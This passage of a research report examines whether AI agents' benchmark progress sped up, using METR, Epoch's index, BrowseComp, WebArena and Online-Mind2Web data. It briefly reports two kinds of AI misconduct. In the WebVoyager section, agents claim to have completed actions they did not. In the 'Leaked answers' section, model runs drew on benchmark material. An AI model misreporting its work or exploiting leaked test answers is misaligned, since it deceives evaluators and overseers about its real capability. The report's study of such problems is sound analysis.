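The result depends as much on where the series ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 162 minutes, five days before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. If the series ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the doubling time after October 2024 would be 5.3 months, and the speed-up over the long-run pace would be less than 20%. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is so wide that the estimate with or without that model could be closer to the truth.

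The gap between the April and October 2024 break dates needs no special explanation, because the date for the capabilities index is uncertain by well over a year, the two series measure different tasks, and METR's series has few records near the break. METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that a constant exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Reasoning models had been available for only six months by then, so a lasting change of pace would have been hard to detect.

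### Did progress speed up again in late 2026?

The separate-lines estimate included a forecast that can be used to check for another break. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI extended the reasoning trend to the end of the year, with a 90% interval for the next record-setting model. For 9 November, the trend value was about 168, with an interval of about 164 to 174.

On that day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174, against 169 for the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra. This was about 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of the interval. GPT-6 Astra's score was well inside the interval for any date that autumn. Even if nothing has changed, about one model in twenty should score above the upper edge, and the chance of seeing at least one grows with every release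 that people check. Bogaart and colleagues call the score notable but stress that it is a single data point.

Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the aim was to produce better-justified uncertainty estimates and let researchers compare models directly. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by about 1 point on average. That is small compared with a 6-point gap, but large enough to determine whether a score of 174 falls inside an interval calculated by the old method.

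The highest scores are also the most sensitive to such changes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. If a revision shrank the underlying gap between them by 5% and changed nothing else, a model 24 points above GPT-5 would gain about 1.3 points without answering any more questions correctly. Perfect scores correspond to infinite log-odds, so Epoch AI counts 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this cut-off. The newest models are likely to have the largest number of perfect scores.

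GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so the high score is probably not specific to one model. But two scores from the same month are not enough to tell a one-time jump from a faster pace. At the old pace, the trend would reach the current record of 174 in mid-April 2027. If no model has beaten 174 by then, the record will be back on the old trend line. If new scores keep rising further above that line, that would be evidence of a new break in the trend. METR's series is little help as a cross-check because of its 16-hour limit, and METR had not published time horizons for several leading models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.5.

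Another break in the index would not necessarily mean that agents had improved as much at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### How many records a test needs

Two points always lie exactly on a line, so an analyst needs at least three on each side of a break to learn anything about the scatter around the two slopes. A reliable test takes more, spread over a longer time. The standard error of a slope is

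σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where σ is the typical distance of a score from the line, tᵢ is the date of each score and t̄ is the average date. Scores far from the average date contribute most to the sum. Spreading the same number of scores over twice the time halves the error, but doubling their number over the same time reduces it by only about a quarter.

In this example, the best score on a benchmark rises by 1 log-odds unit a year before a known date and by 2 afterwards. Records are evenly spaced and scatter around the trend by 0.3 units, or about 7 percentage points near the middle of the scale. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this doubling of pace about as often as shown here.

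| Records on each side | Time on each side | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | 17% |
| 5 | 1 year | 35% |
| 10 | 1 year | 60% |
| 3 | 2 years | 45% |
| 5 | 2 years | 87% |

Five records on each side of the break, spread over about two years each, are a reasonable minimum for detecting a doubling of pace. Detecting a speed-up of 30% or 40% would require many more. Searching for the date of the break would also require many more, because trying different dates makes it more likely that one will show a bend by chance. With only a year on each side, a finding of "no acceleration" means very little, because the test would miss a real doubling four times in ten even with ten records.

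Few benchmarks last long enough to meet this standard. In the example, two years at the old pace and two at the new would raise the best score by 6 log-odds units, from 5% to 95%, which extends beyond the range where scores are most trustworthy. A benchmark published in mid-2024 also has only seven or eight months of results from before the release of Operator and deep research, and researchers can extend that record only by running older models on it.

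## Persistent web research: BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a widely reported test of web research, but it has no scores from before labs began training agents for such work. OpenAI published it in April 2025, two months after releasing deep research, and ran a few older models on it for comparison. There are enough later scores to measure how fast agents improved from early 2025 onwards. There is little evidence about the earlier pace, and the way OpenAI selected the questions lowered the older models' scores.

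### How OpenAI built it

According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), human trainers wrote each of the 1,266 questions by starting with a fact and working backwards, usually combining several clues that each fit many candidates. An invented example is "Which novelist trained as a pharmacist, grew up in a harbour town and once shared a publisher with a certain poet?" Checking that a particular novelist fits takes a few minutes, but finding one may mean going through hundreds of pages.

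The trainers also had to make sure that the questions were difficult. They ran five Google searches to confirm that the answer wasn't on the first page of results, and they aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. They confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 and an early version of deep research all failed. People solved only 29.2% of the questions within two hours when Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI, who created the benchmark, had them try.

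OpenAI compares BrowseComp to programming competitions, which test a useful skill but leave out much of a programmer's job. BrowseComp tests persistence and creativity in searching, but because every question has one indisputable answer, it doesn't test whether an agent can handle a vague request or weigh conflicting evidence in a report.

Running the whole benchmark is expensive, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses a subset of 120 questions, half for developing agents and half for testing them. On 60 questions, an agent with a true success rate of 50% could easily score from 37% to 63%. On all 1,266 questions, the range is about 47% to 53%. Results from small subsets are therefore too noisy to combine with full runs in one trend.

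### The first scores

Wei and colleagues reported these results when they released the benchmark.

| System | Could it browse? | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.9% | −3.9 |
| o1 | No | 9.9% | −2.2 |
| Deep research | Yes | 51.5% | 0.1 |

Browsing did little for GPT-4o, which scored only 1.9% with web access. *What Is BrowseComp?* (Wells, 2026) cites this score as evidence that web access isn't enough when the answer is spread over several sites. o1 scored five times as high without web access, presumably by recalling candidate answers from its training and reasoning about which fitted the clues. Deep research, which could reason and keep searching the web for up to half an hour, solved about half the questions.

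Wei and colleagues note that it was also trained on data that specifically taught it to answer BrowseComp-type questions, so its score is weak evidence of its performance on other kinds of research tasks.

These four results don't show how much browsing, reasoning and training each contributed, because deep research had all three and none of the others had more than one. The general model o3 scored 49.7%, according to the scores compiled in Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, so solving about half the questions did not require a dedicated research product. However, OpenAI had also trained o3 to use tools.

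### Why the comparison with 2024 is unreliable

Deep research scored 4.0 log-odds units higher than GPT-4o with browsing. GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 90.1% in April 2026, was only about 2.1 units above deep research. Since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, nine months before deep research, these figures imply that agents improved by about 5.5 units a year until February 2025 and by 1.8 units a year afterwards. Taken at face value, this is a large one-time jump followed by slower progress rather than a lasting acceleration.

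The main problem with this reading is that the low early scores were partly a result of how the questions were selected. The trainers kept questions that GPT-4o, o1 and an early deep-research model had failed. A model that always answers a given question the same way would score zero on questions it had already failed, even if it could have solved many that the trainers rejected. The trainers did not filter the questions against models released later. The filter probably lowered deep research's score too, but by less, because the trainers had used an earlier version of it. This kind of selection also affects other benchmarks.

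By a rough calculation, screening would have had to remove more than nine-tenths of GPT-4o's successes to create the whole jump. If agents had improved at 1.8 units a year throughout, GPT-4o with browsing would have been about 1.3 units behind deep research and would have scored around 22%. It actually scored 1.9%, or about 24 questions. Screening could in principle have removed that many successes, but GPT-4o probably couldn't have solved 22% of the candidate questions, given that five Google searches didn't turn up the answers. Some of the jump is therefore probably real, but how much is unknown.

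Results on the benchmark's Chinese counterpart also suggest that the 4.0-unit gap between the two systems does not hold generally. On the 289 questions of *BrowseComp-ZH*, GPT-4o scored 6.2% and deep research 42.9%, a gap of 2.4 units. The two benchmarks' questions differ in language and probably in difficulty, so screening may explain only part of the difference between the gaps.

Even if GPT-4o's score were fair, a single browsing agent from before 2025 would give only a starting level, not a rate of progress. The old pace, b in the equation used earlier, is therefore unknown, so BrowseComp cannot establish whether the new pace is faster.

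### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

The record of scores since deep research is much better. The scores below come mostly from the labs' own announcements. Wizwand collected those for 2025, and Steel.dev collected those from December 2025 on. Steel.dev's leaderboard also lists the settings behind each result.

| Release | System | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deep research | 51.5% | 0.06 |
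| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | 0.80 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9% | 0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | 1.26 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 1.81 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 2.38 |

The record BrowseComp score rose at about 1.6 units a year until July 2025 and 1.2 a year from then until December, so progress did not speed up. GPT-5 did not set a record, because ChatGPT agent had already scored 14 points higher. Tracking only the well-known models, from deep research to GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, would therefore give an apparent tenfold speed-up during 2025, from 0.3 units a year to 3.1.

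The pace then rose to about 2.7 units a year between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. That is almost double the 2025 average, but it lasted only four months, and labs were also changing the software around their models. The rise also came a year or more after reasoning models and agent training arrived, so it would be poor evidence that either caused an immediate change of pace.

The record has barely moved since April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for the new model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.1 points, or about 14 questions, and each score has a sampling error of around 1.5 points either way, so the benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Claude Fable 5 also has two different scores, 87.4% in OpenAI's table and 88.0% in a measurement by the AI company Thinking Machines.

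The ceiling on scores may explain part of the slowdown since April. If flawed questions limit scores to 95%, the gain from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra rises from 0.17 to 0.35 units, which is still a slower pace than before. The ceiling can't be much lower than 95%, because one system has scored 93.3%.

Weaker systems still have room to improve and are catching up quickly. In September 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about the same in February, when it was one of the strongest models.

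### How software and budgets move the score

A long search produces more text than a model can take in at once. Agents handle this with context management, which removes or condenses old material so that the search can continue. One common method is compaction, in which the model summarises its work when the text reaches a certain length, then continues from the summary. Another way to extend a search is to split it between several agents that work in parallel.

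These choices can change a score as much as several months of progress does. Zhipu AI published scores for its GLM-4.7 model with and without context management. Most of the other pairs of scores below appear on Steel.dev's leaderboard. R&D World (2026) also lists the two Claude pairs, which come from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Change | Lower score | Higher score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
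| GLM-4.7 | Context management added | 52.0% | 67.5% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 | Old context discarded instead of folded | 69.0% | 78.6% | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | Compaction instead of a full 1-million-token context | 90.4% | 91.2% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four parallel agents | 90.4% | 92.2% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several agents | 84.3% | 88.5% | 0.36 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Several agents | 88.0% | 93.3% | 0.64 |

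At the frontier's rate of 1.8 units a year, GLM-4.7's gain equals a little over four months of progress. A trend that compares an early model without context management to a later one with it would count all of that gain as improvement in the later model.

Product tier has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1% against 84.4% for GPT-5.5, a difference of 0.5 units, and costs six times as much per token. The record in the table above includes three Pro or agent products, so it shows the best result available at almost any price. OpenAI's standard models rose from 54.9% for GPT-5 to 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, or about 2 units a year.

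Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that compaction let the model work far past its context limit while Anthropic controlled the total number of tokens it used. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million made a substantial difference on the hardest questions, though most questions didn't need the full allowance. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from the higher limit. The same software change therefore raises different models' scores by different amounts, so an analyst can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

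The models were getting better at searching, so larger token budgets don't explain all of the gains. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 when both used the same number of tokens on average. According to Steel.dev, Claude Mythos Preview then beat Claude Opus 4.6 with about a fifth as many tokens.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with its separate thinking mode turned off because the model did better that way, which complicates the idea that reasoning drove these gains. The model could still write text between searches, and its training may have depended on long reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless for web research. But thinking longer before each step can evidently be a poor use of a model's budget.

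In Anthropic's multi-agent version, a coordinating agent has no search tools and can only assign work to other agents. Each of those agents can take in 200,000 tokens and use search, page fetching and code. This setup scored 2.8 points higher than the best single agent. It adds both computation and a way of dividing the work, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Scores also depend on the search engine. OpenRouter runs the same models with four search providers and with limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and the 25-turn limit. This is consistent with Anthropic's own figure of 90.8%, which falls within the result's 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 91.3%.

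### Leaked answers

Some runs of Claude Opus 4.6 drew on material from the benchmark. Anthropic corrected the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% and the multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Each correction is equivalent to three questions, or about 0.02 log-odds units, far too little to affect the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports somewhat larger corrections, from 74.72% to 74.01% and from 82.62% to 82.07%.

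Checks of this kind examine what an agent did during the test, so they might not reveal an answer that the model memorised during training. This risk grows as a benchmark ages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, more than a year after OpenAI published BrowseComp. It also lists websites that Anthropic blocked during the test, but blocking a site doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Running new models without web access would help, since an unusually high score could be a sign of memorised answers. o1's 9.9% is a useful reference point, though a newer model could also beat it by knowing more, without having memorised the answers.

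### BrowseComp-Plus and its fixed collection of documents

Web pages and search engines change, so two scores a year apart may reflect different conditions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removed this problem by giving every agent the same 100,195 documents. The researchers used o3 to find web pages supporting the known answer to each BrowseComp question, then had 14 student annotators check that the pages established every clue. The checking took more than 400 hours and left 830 of the 1,266 questions. For each question, the researchers also added dozens of misleading pages from related searches.

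Because the documents are fixed, researchers can change the model, the search tool or the amount of reasoning one at a time. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an old method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches by meaning. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

| Model | Score with BM25 | Score with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
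|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 4.1% | 13.4% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 21.1% | 34.6% | 23.9 |

The better search tool raised GPT-4.1's score by 1.2 log-odds units and GPT-5's by 0.6. Improvements in commercial search since 2024 could therefore explain a noticeable part of the rise in scores on the original benchmark.

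Finding the evidence is much harder than using it. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents at the start, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, answered 83.3% correctly with the documents but only 10.4% when it had to search for them. Its reasoning training evidently did not make it persistent, since it averaged fewer than one search per question even though its instructions told it to use the search tool.

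GPT-4.1 and o3 are the closest thing here to a comparison between the old and new kinds of model. OpenAI released both in April 2025, but only o3 is a reasoning model. With the better search tool, o3 led by 1.2 units, and with BM25 it led by 1.7. This is good evidence that the newer training produced better web researchers under the same conditions. However, Chen and colleagues dropped 124 questions for which o3 failed to provide evidence, and they built much of the collection from pages that o3 had found. Both choices may have favoured o3.

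The gpt-oss results show how much persistence can add when the model stays the same. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the 20-billion-parameter model's score by 1.2 units, as much as the difference between GPT-4.1 and o3 with the same search tool. Most of the gain came by medium effort, where the model made about 14 searches and scored 29.9%. Ten more searches at high effort added less than five points. The number of searches doesn't fully explain the scores, since gpt-oss-20B at high effort searched as often as o3 and scored 29 points lower. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a large gain either. *CAFE* (2026) reports that it raised a small fine-tuned model's score only from 5.3% to 6.8%.

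A fixed collection is also less realistic. When Chen and colleagues expanded the collection to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's score with the better search tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They tested only two weak agents this way, so it is uncertain how strong ones would be affected. *CORE* (2026) uses a harder variant in which agents search 553 million documents from a separately built web collection.

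Chen and colleagues tested no commercial model from before spring 2025 on BrowseComp-Plus, so they didn't measure the earlier pace of progress. Researchers could fill part of that gap by running several models from 2023 and 2024 on the same documents. The original screening would still affect the results, because all 830 questions come from the set that GPT-4o and o1 had already failed.

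## Acting on websites: WebArena and Online-Mind2Web

WebArena is the best test in this report of whether agents' pace of progress changed, because it has more than thirteen months of scores from before o1-preview's release in September 2024. Excluding one proprietary agent from August 2024, the highest score to date rose at the same pace in log-odds before and after that release. With that agent included, progress slowed. A separate study of live websites found that agents from 2024 performed almost the same as one another, but that performance jumped in early 2025.

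### Tasks that change the site

An agent operating a website can make changes it may be unable to undo, whereas an agent looking up a fact loses only time if it opens the wrong page. One WebArena task is to delete all reviews by a certain "scammer", and an agent that deletes someone else's review may have no way to restore it. Other tasks only require finding information, such as when the user last bought shampoo, but the answer is in one account's order history, which the agent has to reach through the shop's menus.

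Zhou and colleagues run the sites on their own servers and can reset them to the same starting state, so an agent tested in 2026 finds the same shop as one tested in 2023. When a task asks for information, the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, it requires identical text, looks for certain words, or has GPT-4 decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. When a task requires a change to a site, a program inspects the result. For example, if the agent has to post a question on the New York forum, the program opens the newest post and checks its forum and text. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response to them is "N/A".

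Five graduate students completed 78% of a sample of tasks, taking just under two minutes on average. GPT-4 completed 14.4%. It completed only 11.7% when the prompt told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, because it then gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks.

### The record since July 2023

Most of the scores below come from Steel.dev, which also tracks the models and software behind them.

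| Date | System | Score | Log-odds | Model and training | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | WebArena baseline | 14.4% | −1.78 | GPT-4 | One general prompt |
| By July 2024 | SteP | 33.5% | −0.69 | GPT-4 Turbo | 14 hand-written policies |
| August 2024 | AWA 1.5 (Jace AI) | 57.1% | 0.29 | Undisclosed | Proprietary |
| August 2024 | WebPilot | 37.2% | −0.52 | GPT-4 family | Several agents with search |
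| October 2024 | AgentOccam-Judge | 45.7% | −0.17 | GPT-4 Turbo | Simplified pages, second model call to choose actions |
| December 2024 | ScribeAgent | 53.0% | 0.12 | GPT-4o and a 32B model fine-tuned on recorded workflows | Two models |
| January 2025 | Operator | 58.1% | 0.33 | GPT-4o base, reinforcement learning | Site-specific hints |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | 61.7% | 0.48 | Undisclosed | Site-specific hints |
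| September 2025 | DeepSky Agent | 66.9% | 0.70 | Undisclosed | Several agents |
| October 2025 | Claude Code + GBOX | 68.0% | 0.75 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several agents, site-specific prompts |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2% | 0.91 | GPT-5 | Generates knowledge about each site |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% | 0.92 | Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned 72B vision model | Several agents, site-specific hints |
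| February 2026 | WebTactix | 73.2% | 1.00 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Tree search |

WebPilot, AgentOccam-Judge and ScribeAgent set records only if one leaves out Jace AI's agent. SteP's date is approximate because its paper first appeared in October 2023, a month before OpenAI released the model SteP used. WebTactix's reported score of 74.3% excludes 13 tasks. Its 594 successes are 73.2% of all 812 tasks.

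Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) report a later, higher score of 75.7% in *cotomi Act*, for a browser agent from the Japanese company NEC. They found that the automatic checker accepted some failures and rejected some successes, and they had three people verify every result, so the score isn't comparable with the others.

### The pace before and after September 2024

The simplest way to measure pace is to divide the rise in the record score by the time it took, separately for the period up to the release of o1-preview and the period from then to the last record.

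| Entries counted | Points a year, before | Points a year, after | Log-odds a year, before | Log-odds a year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 11 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| All except Jace AI's | 20 | 25 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Only agents without site-specific instructions | 19 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row runs from GPT-4 to Agent Workflow Memory (35.5% in September 2024) and then to Claude Opus 4.5 (65.3% in November 2025).

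Whether the results show a sharp slowdown or no change therefore depends on whether Jace AI's entry is counted. Jace AI's *AWA 1.5 Achieves Breakthrough Performance on WebArena Benchmark* (2024) reports the 57.1% score five weeks before o1-preview came out, when the previous record was 35.8%. No other agent reached that level until Operator did in January 2025. Jace AI's agent is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether it was unusually good at using websites in general or unusually well adapted to the ones in WebArena. But there is no specific reason to exclude the score. Jace AI describes several problems that lowered it, including a broken map, a forum that limited how often the agent could load pages, and its own decision to run five to ten tasks at once.

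The measured change in pace also depends on the highest score agents can reach. Reviewers of WebArena's tasks expected scores to level off at around 80%. If they were right, the pace without Jace AI's entry rises from 1.2 log-odds units a year to 1.8, a clear acceleration. With an 85% ceiling, still without that entry, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5. With the entry and an 80% ceiling, it falls from 2.1 to 1.0. WebTactix has already reached 91% of the 80% ceiling, so the figures adjusted for a ceiling are weak evidence of a faster pace.

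Without Jace AI's entry, the later gains were also uneven. The record rose by 1.0 unit in the five months to February 2025 and by only 0.5 in the following year, which looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting acceleration. But almost two-thirds of that jump came from ScribeAgent and AgentOccam-Judge, which ran on a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Neither used a reasoning model or agentic reinforcement learning. Their gains came from better software and fine-tuning, though an analyst who saw only the dates and scores could easily credit the new training.

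### Agents fitted to the benchmark

The early record has another weakness. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that the developers of SteP, then the leader with 35.8%, had written policies for the specific kinds of task in WebArena. For example, several tasks require visiting a forum user's profile, so SteP had a policy of adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This fails if the site changes its address format, and on other sites that use a different one. WebArena had no held-out tasks that could have exposed the problem.

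Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) describe this design openly in *SteP*. They grouped WebArena's tasks by type and wrote 14 sets of instructions and examples, which the agent could call on as needed. The success rate rose most on the forum, from 11% to 59%. Some of the improvement came from the method itself, since the agent scored 33% overall when it could call the instructions separately and 23% when they were all in one long prompt. SteP's developers wanted to automate known tasks reliably, which *AI Agents That Matter* notes is a different goal from WebArena's, so the problem is how other people interpret the score.

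In WebArena's first year, the record rose by 1.2 log-odds units. Without SteP, which used hand-written policies, it rose by only about 0.6, to the 23.5% of the next-best agent on Steel.dev's list. Excluding SteP therefore halves the early pace and makes later progress look like acceleration, but only if the early period ends in July 2024. By September, *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) had reached 35.5% with an agent that used no human-written routines and built up its own as it worked through the tasks. SteP's policies brought this level of performance forward by some months but hardly affect the slope up to September.

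Developers kept tailoring agents to WebArena afterwards. Oyamada and colleagues list Operator, CUGA and OpAgent as using site-specific prompts, so it would be unfair to remove such agents only from the early results. In *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*, Marreed, Oved and colleagues (2025) attribute CUGA's record score to repeated rounds of evaluation, analysis and refinement. This is normal engineering, but on a benchmark without held-out tasks, each round can also fit the agent more closely to the test.

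Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a single agent with general instructions instead of site-specific prompts. The model scored 65.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.5%. The test conditions still differed from those in 2023, because Anthropic replaced GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge of free-form answers and rewrote the judge's prompt.

Scaffolds make an even bigger difference on WebArena than on BrowseComp. GPT-4o scored 13.1% with a basic set-up in 2024 and 54.6% with the WebOperator scaffold in December 2025. The gap is 2.1 log-odds units, or almost two years of progress at the usual pace, although the two runs may have used different versions of GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena (refactored)* lists GPT-5 at 26.4% with a basic scaffold and about 70% with AgentOccam.

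Results from the basic set-ups give a rough idea of how fast the models themselves improved. GPT-4 scored 11.7% in mid-2023 when told to stop at impossible tasks, and GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, 13.1%, in May 2024. GPT-5 scored 26.4% fifteen months later, a gain of 0.9 units. That would be a marked acceleration, which the overall record doesn't show because scaffolds improved so much in 2024. But three runs are too few to establish it, and GPT-5 ran on a modified version of the benchmark.

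### Errors in the automatic checks

WebArena's checker also seems to have underrated newer agents more than older ones. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from AgentRewardBench, a project where people judged agents' recorded attempts at tasks from several benchmarks.

| Model | Success on WebArena tasks, automatic checks | Success on the same tasks, human judges |
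|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 22.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 0.26 log-odds units according to the automatic checks and by 0.52 according to human judges. A checker like this could therefore understate a real improvement by half. The human judges also found that about a fifth of the attempts it passed were failures. The developers of the highest-scoring agents had a strong incentive to learn the required answer formats, so their agents probably lost fewer points to the checker's errors than the models in this table did.

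A careful agent could beat the students' 78%, because Zhou and colleagues traced half of the students' failures to misread requests, incomplete answers and unfinished work. *WebATLAS* (2025) nevertheless cites that figure as evidence that many of the tasks can't be performed. NEC's agent scored 80.4% on the 179 tasks in the human study, but its lead of about four tasks is too small to show that it is better than the students. Agents also tend to do better on those 179 tasks than on the full set, so the students' score is a slightly too high standard for agents that ran all 812.

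Claude Opus 4.5 gained relatively little from extra attempts. It solved 65.3% of tasks on the first try and 72.4% at least once in four tries, so many of the tasks it failed, it failed every time. Broken tasks could explain this, but so could a persistent weakness in the model.

The software company ServiceNow has since corrected the benchmark after an audit of all 812 tasks. *WebArena Verified* keeps the original sites but repairs faulty checks and clarifies ambiguous instructions. Agents must now return answers in a fixed format, so a program can check them without searching for words or consulting a language model. For tasks that change a site, the new checks examine what happened on the server. ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* dates the public release to December 2025.

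OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports scores on the corrected version of 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2. The difference is smaller than the sampling error of a single run, about three points either way. The corrected version has no results from 2023 or 2024, but the sites haven't changed, so researchers could still run the older agents on it. That would be the most direct way to find out whether the pace of progress changed on WebArena.

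### Older and newer agents on live websites

Xue and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing older and newer agents side by side. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. They checked 650 tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions, so they kept or rewrote usable tasks and added new ones. They started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

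| Agent | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | −0.81 |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | −0.94 |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | −0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 computer use | 29.0% | −0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 computer use | 56.3% | 0.25 |
| Operator | 61.3% | 0.46 |

SeeAct is a simple agent from early 2024, and none of the three agents that followed it that year did better. Operator, released in January 2025, beat SeeAct by 1.3 log-odds units, and Claude 3.7, released a month later, beat it by 1.1. With 300 tasks, each score has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. That could explain the differences among the first four agents, but the jump to the last two is far too large to be chance.

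This is the best evidence in this section that something changed in early 2025. The two versions of Claude came out four months apart, and the success rate nearly doubled between them. Anthropic had trained both to operate computers, so that training alone can't explain the difference. Operator was also more persistent than the other agents. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and it spent up to 44 minutes on hard ones. It rechecked its work and corrected missing filters, while the weaker agents tended to repeat themselves or stop early. Putting a newer model into the old software gave a smaller gain, with *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reporting 42.3% for SeeAct with GPT-5.

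WebArena's record rose by at least 1.3 units between early 2024 and the end of the year if SteP's policies are left out, while the agents in this study stayed at around 30%. Part of the WebArena progress may have been specific to its handful of sites. But Xue and colleagues didn't test the agents that held the WebArena records, so some of those might have beaten SeeAct on live sites too.

### The 90% scores on WebVoyager

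Companies had been reporting much higher scores on another live-site benchmark, WebVoyager. Browser Use and Operator both scored close to 90% there, but on Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use completed 30% of the tasks and Operator 61%. Anyone who relied on WebVoyager would have concluded that web agents had little room left to improve by the end of 2024 and that Operator added little.

WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks. To see how easy they were, Xue and colleagues built an agent that could only search Google and open one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from their own benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic judge also reads the agent's final message, and agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. The judge agreed with human evaluators only about three-quarters of the time. *Emergence WebVoyager*,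 a later audit, found ambiguous tasks and inconsistent testing procedures, and proposed common rules for running the benchmark.

### Results since the study

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scores 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots. That is 2.1 log-odds units above Operator's score from a little over a year earlier. Scores barely rose in 2024 and jumped in early 2025, so continued progress at this speed would fit a lasting acceleration, but the judges may not have been equally strict. Xue and colleagues' automatic judge scored the same Operator attempts at 71.8% when the judge used GPT-4o and 58.3% when it used o4-mini. GPT-5.4 is still 1.6 units above the higher of these scores. The tasks may also differ slightly, because the researchers replace any that stop working.

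Online-Mind2Web can now measure little further progress. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it cited Mind2Web as a measure of speed, reporting that the model and its updated software finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents still fail many web tasks on harder benchmarks. On *WebArena-Pro*, which has 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications and includes audio and video, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 37.0%. The tasks in *CAP* (2026) span 2 to 14 websites each, and the best agent completed 8.0% of them. People completed only 10.0%, partly because a single mistake in a long task counts as failure. Neither benchmark has results from before 2025 to compare with.

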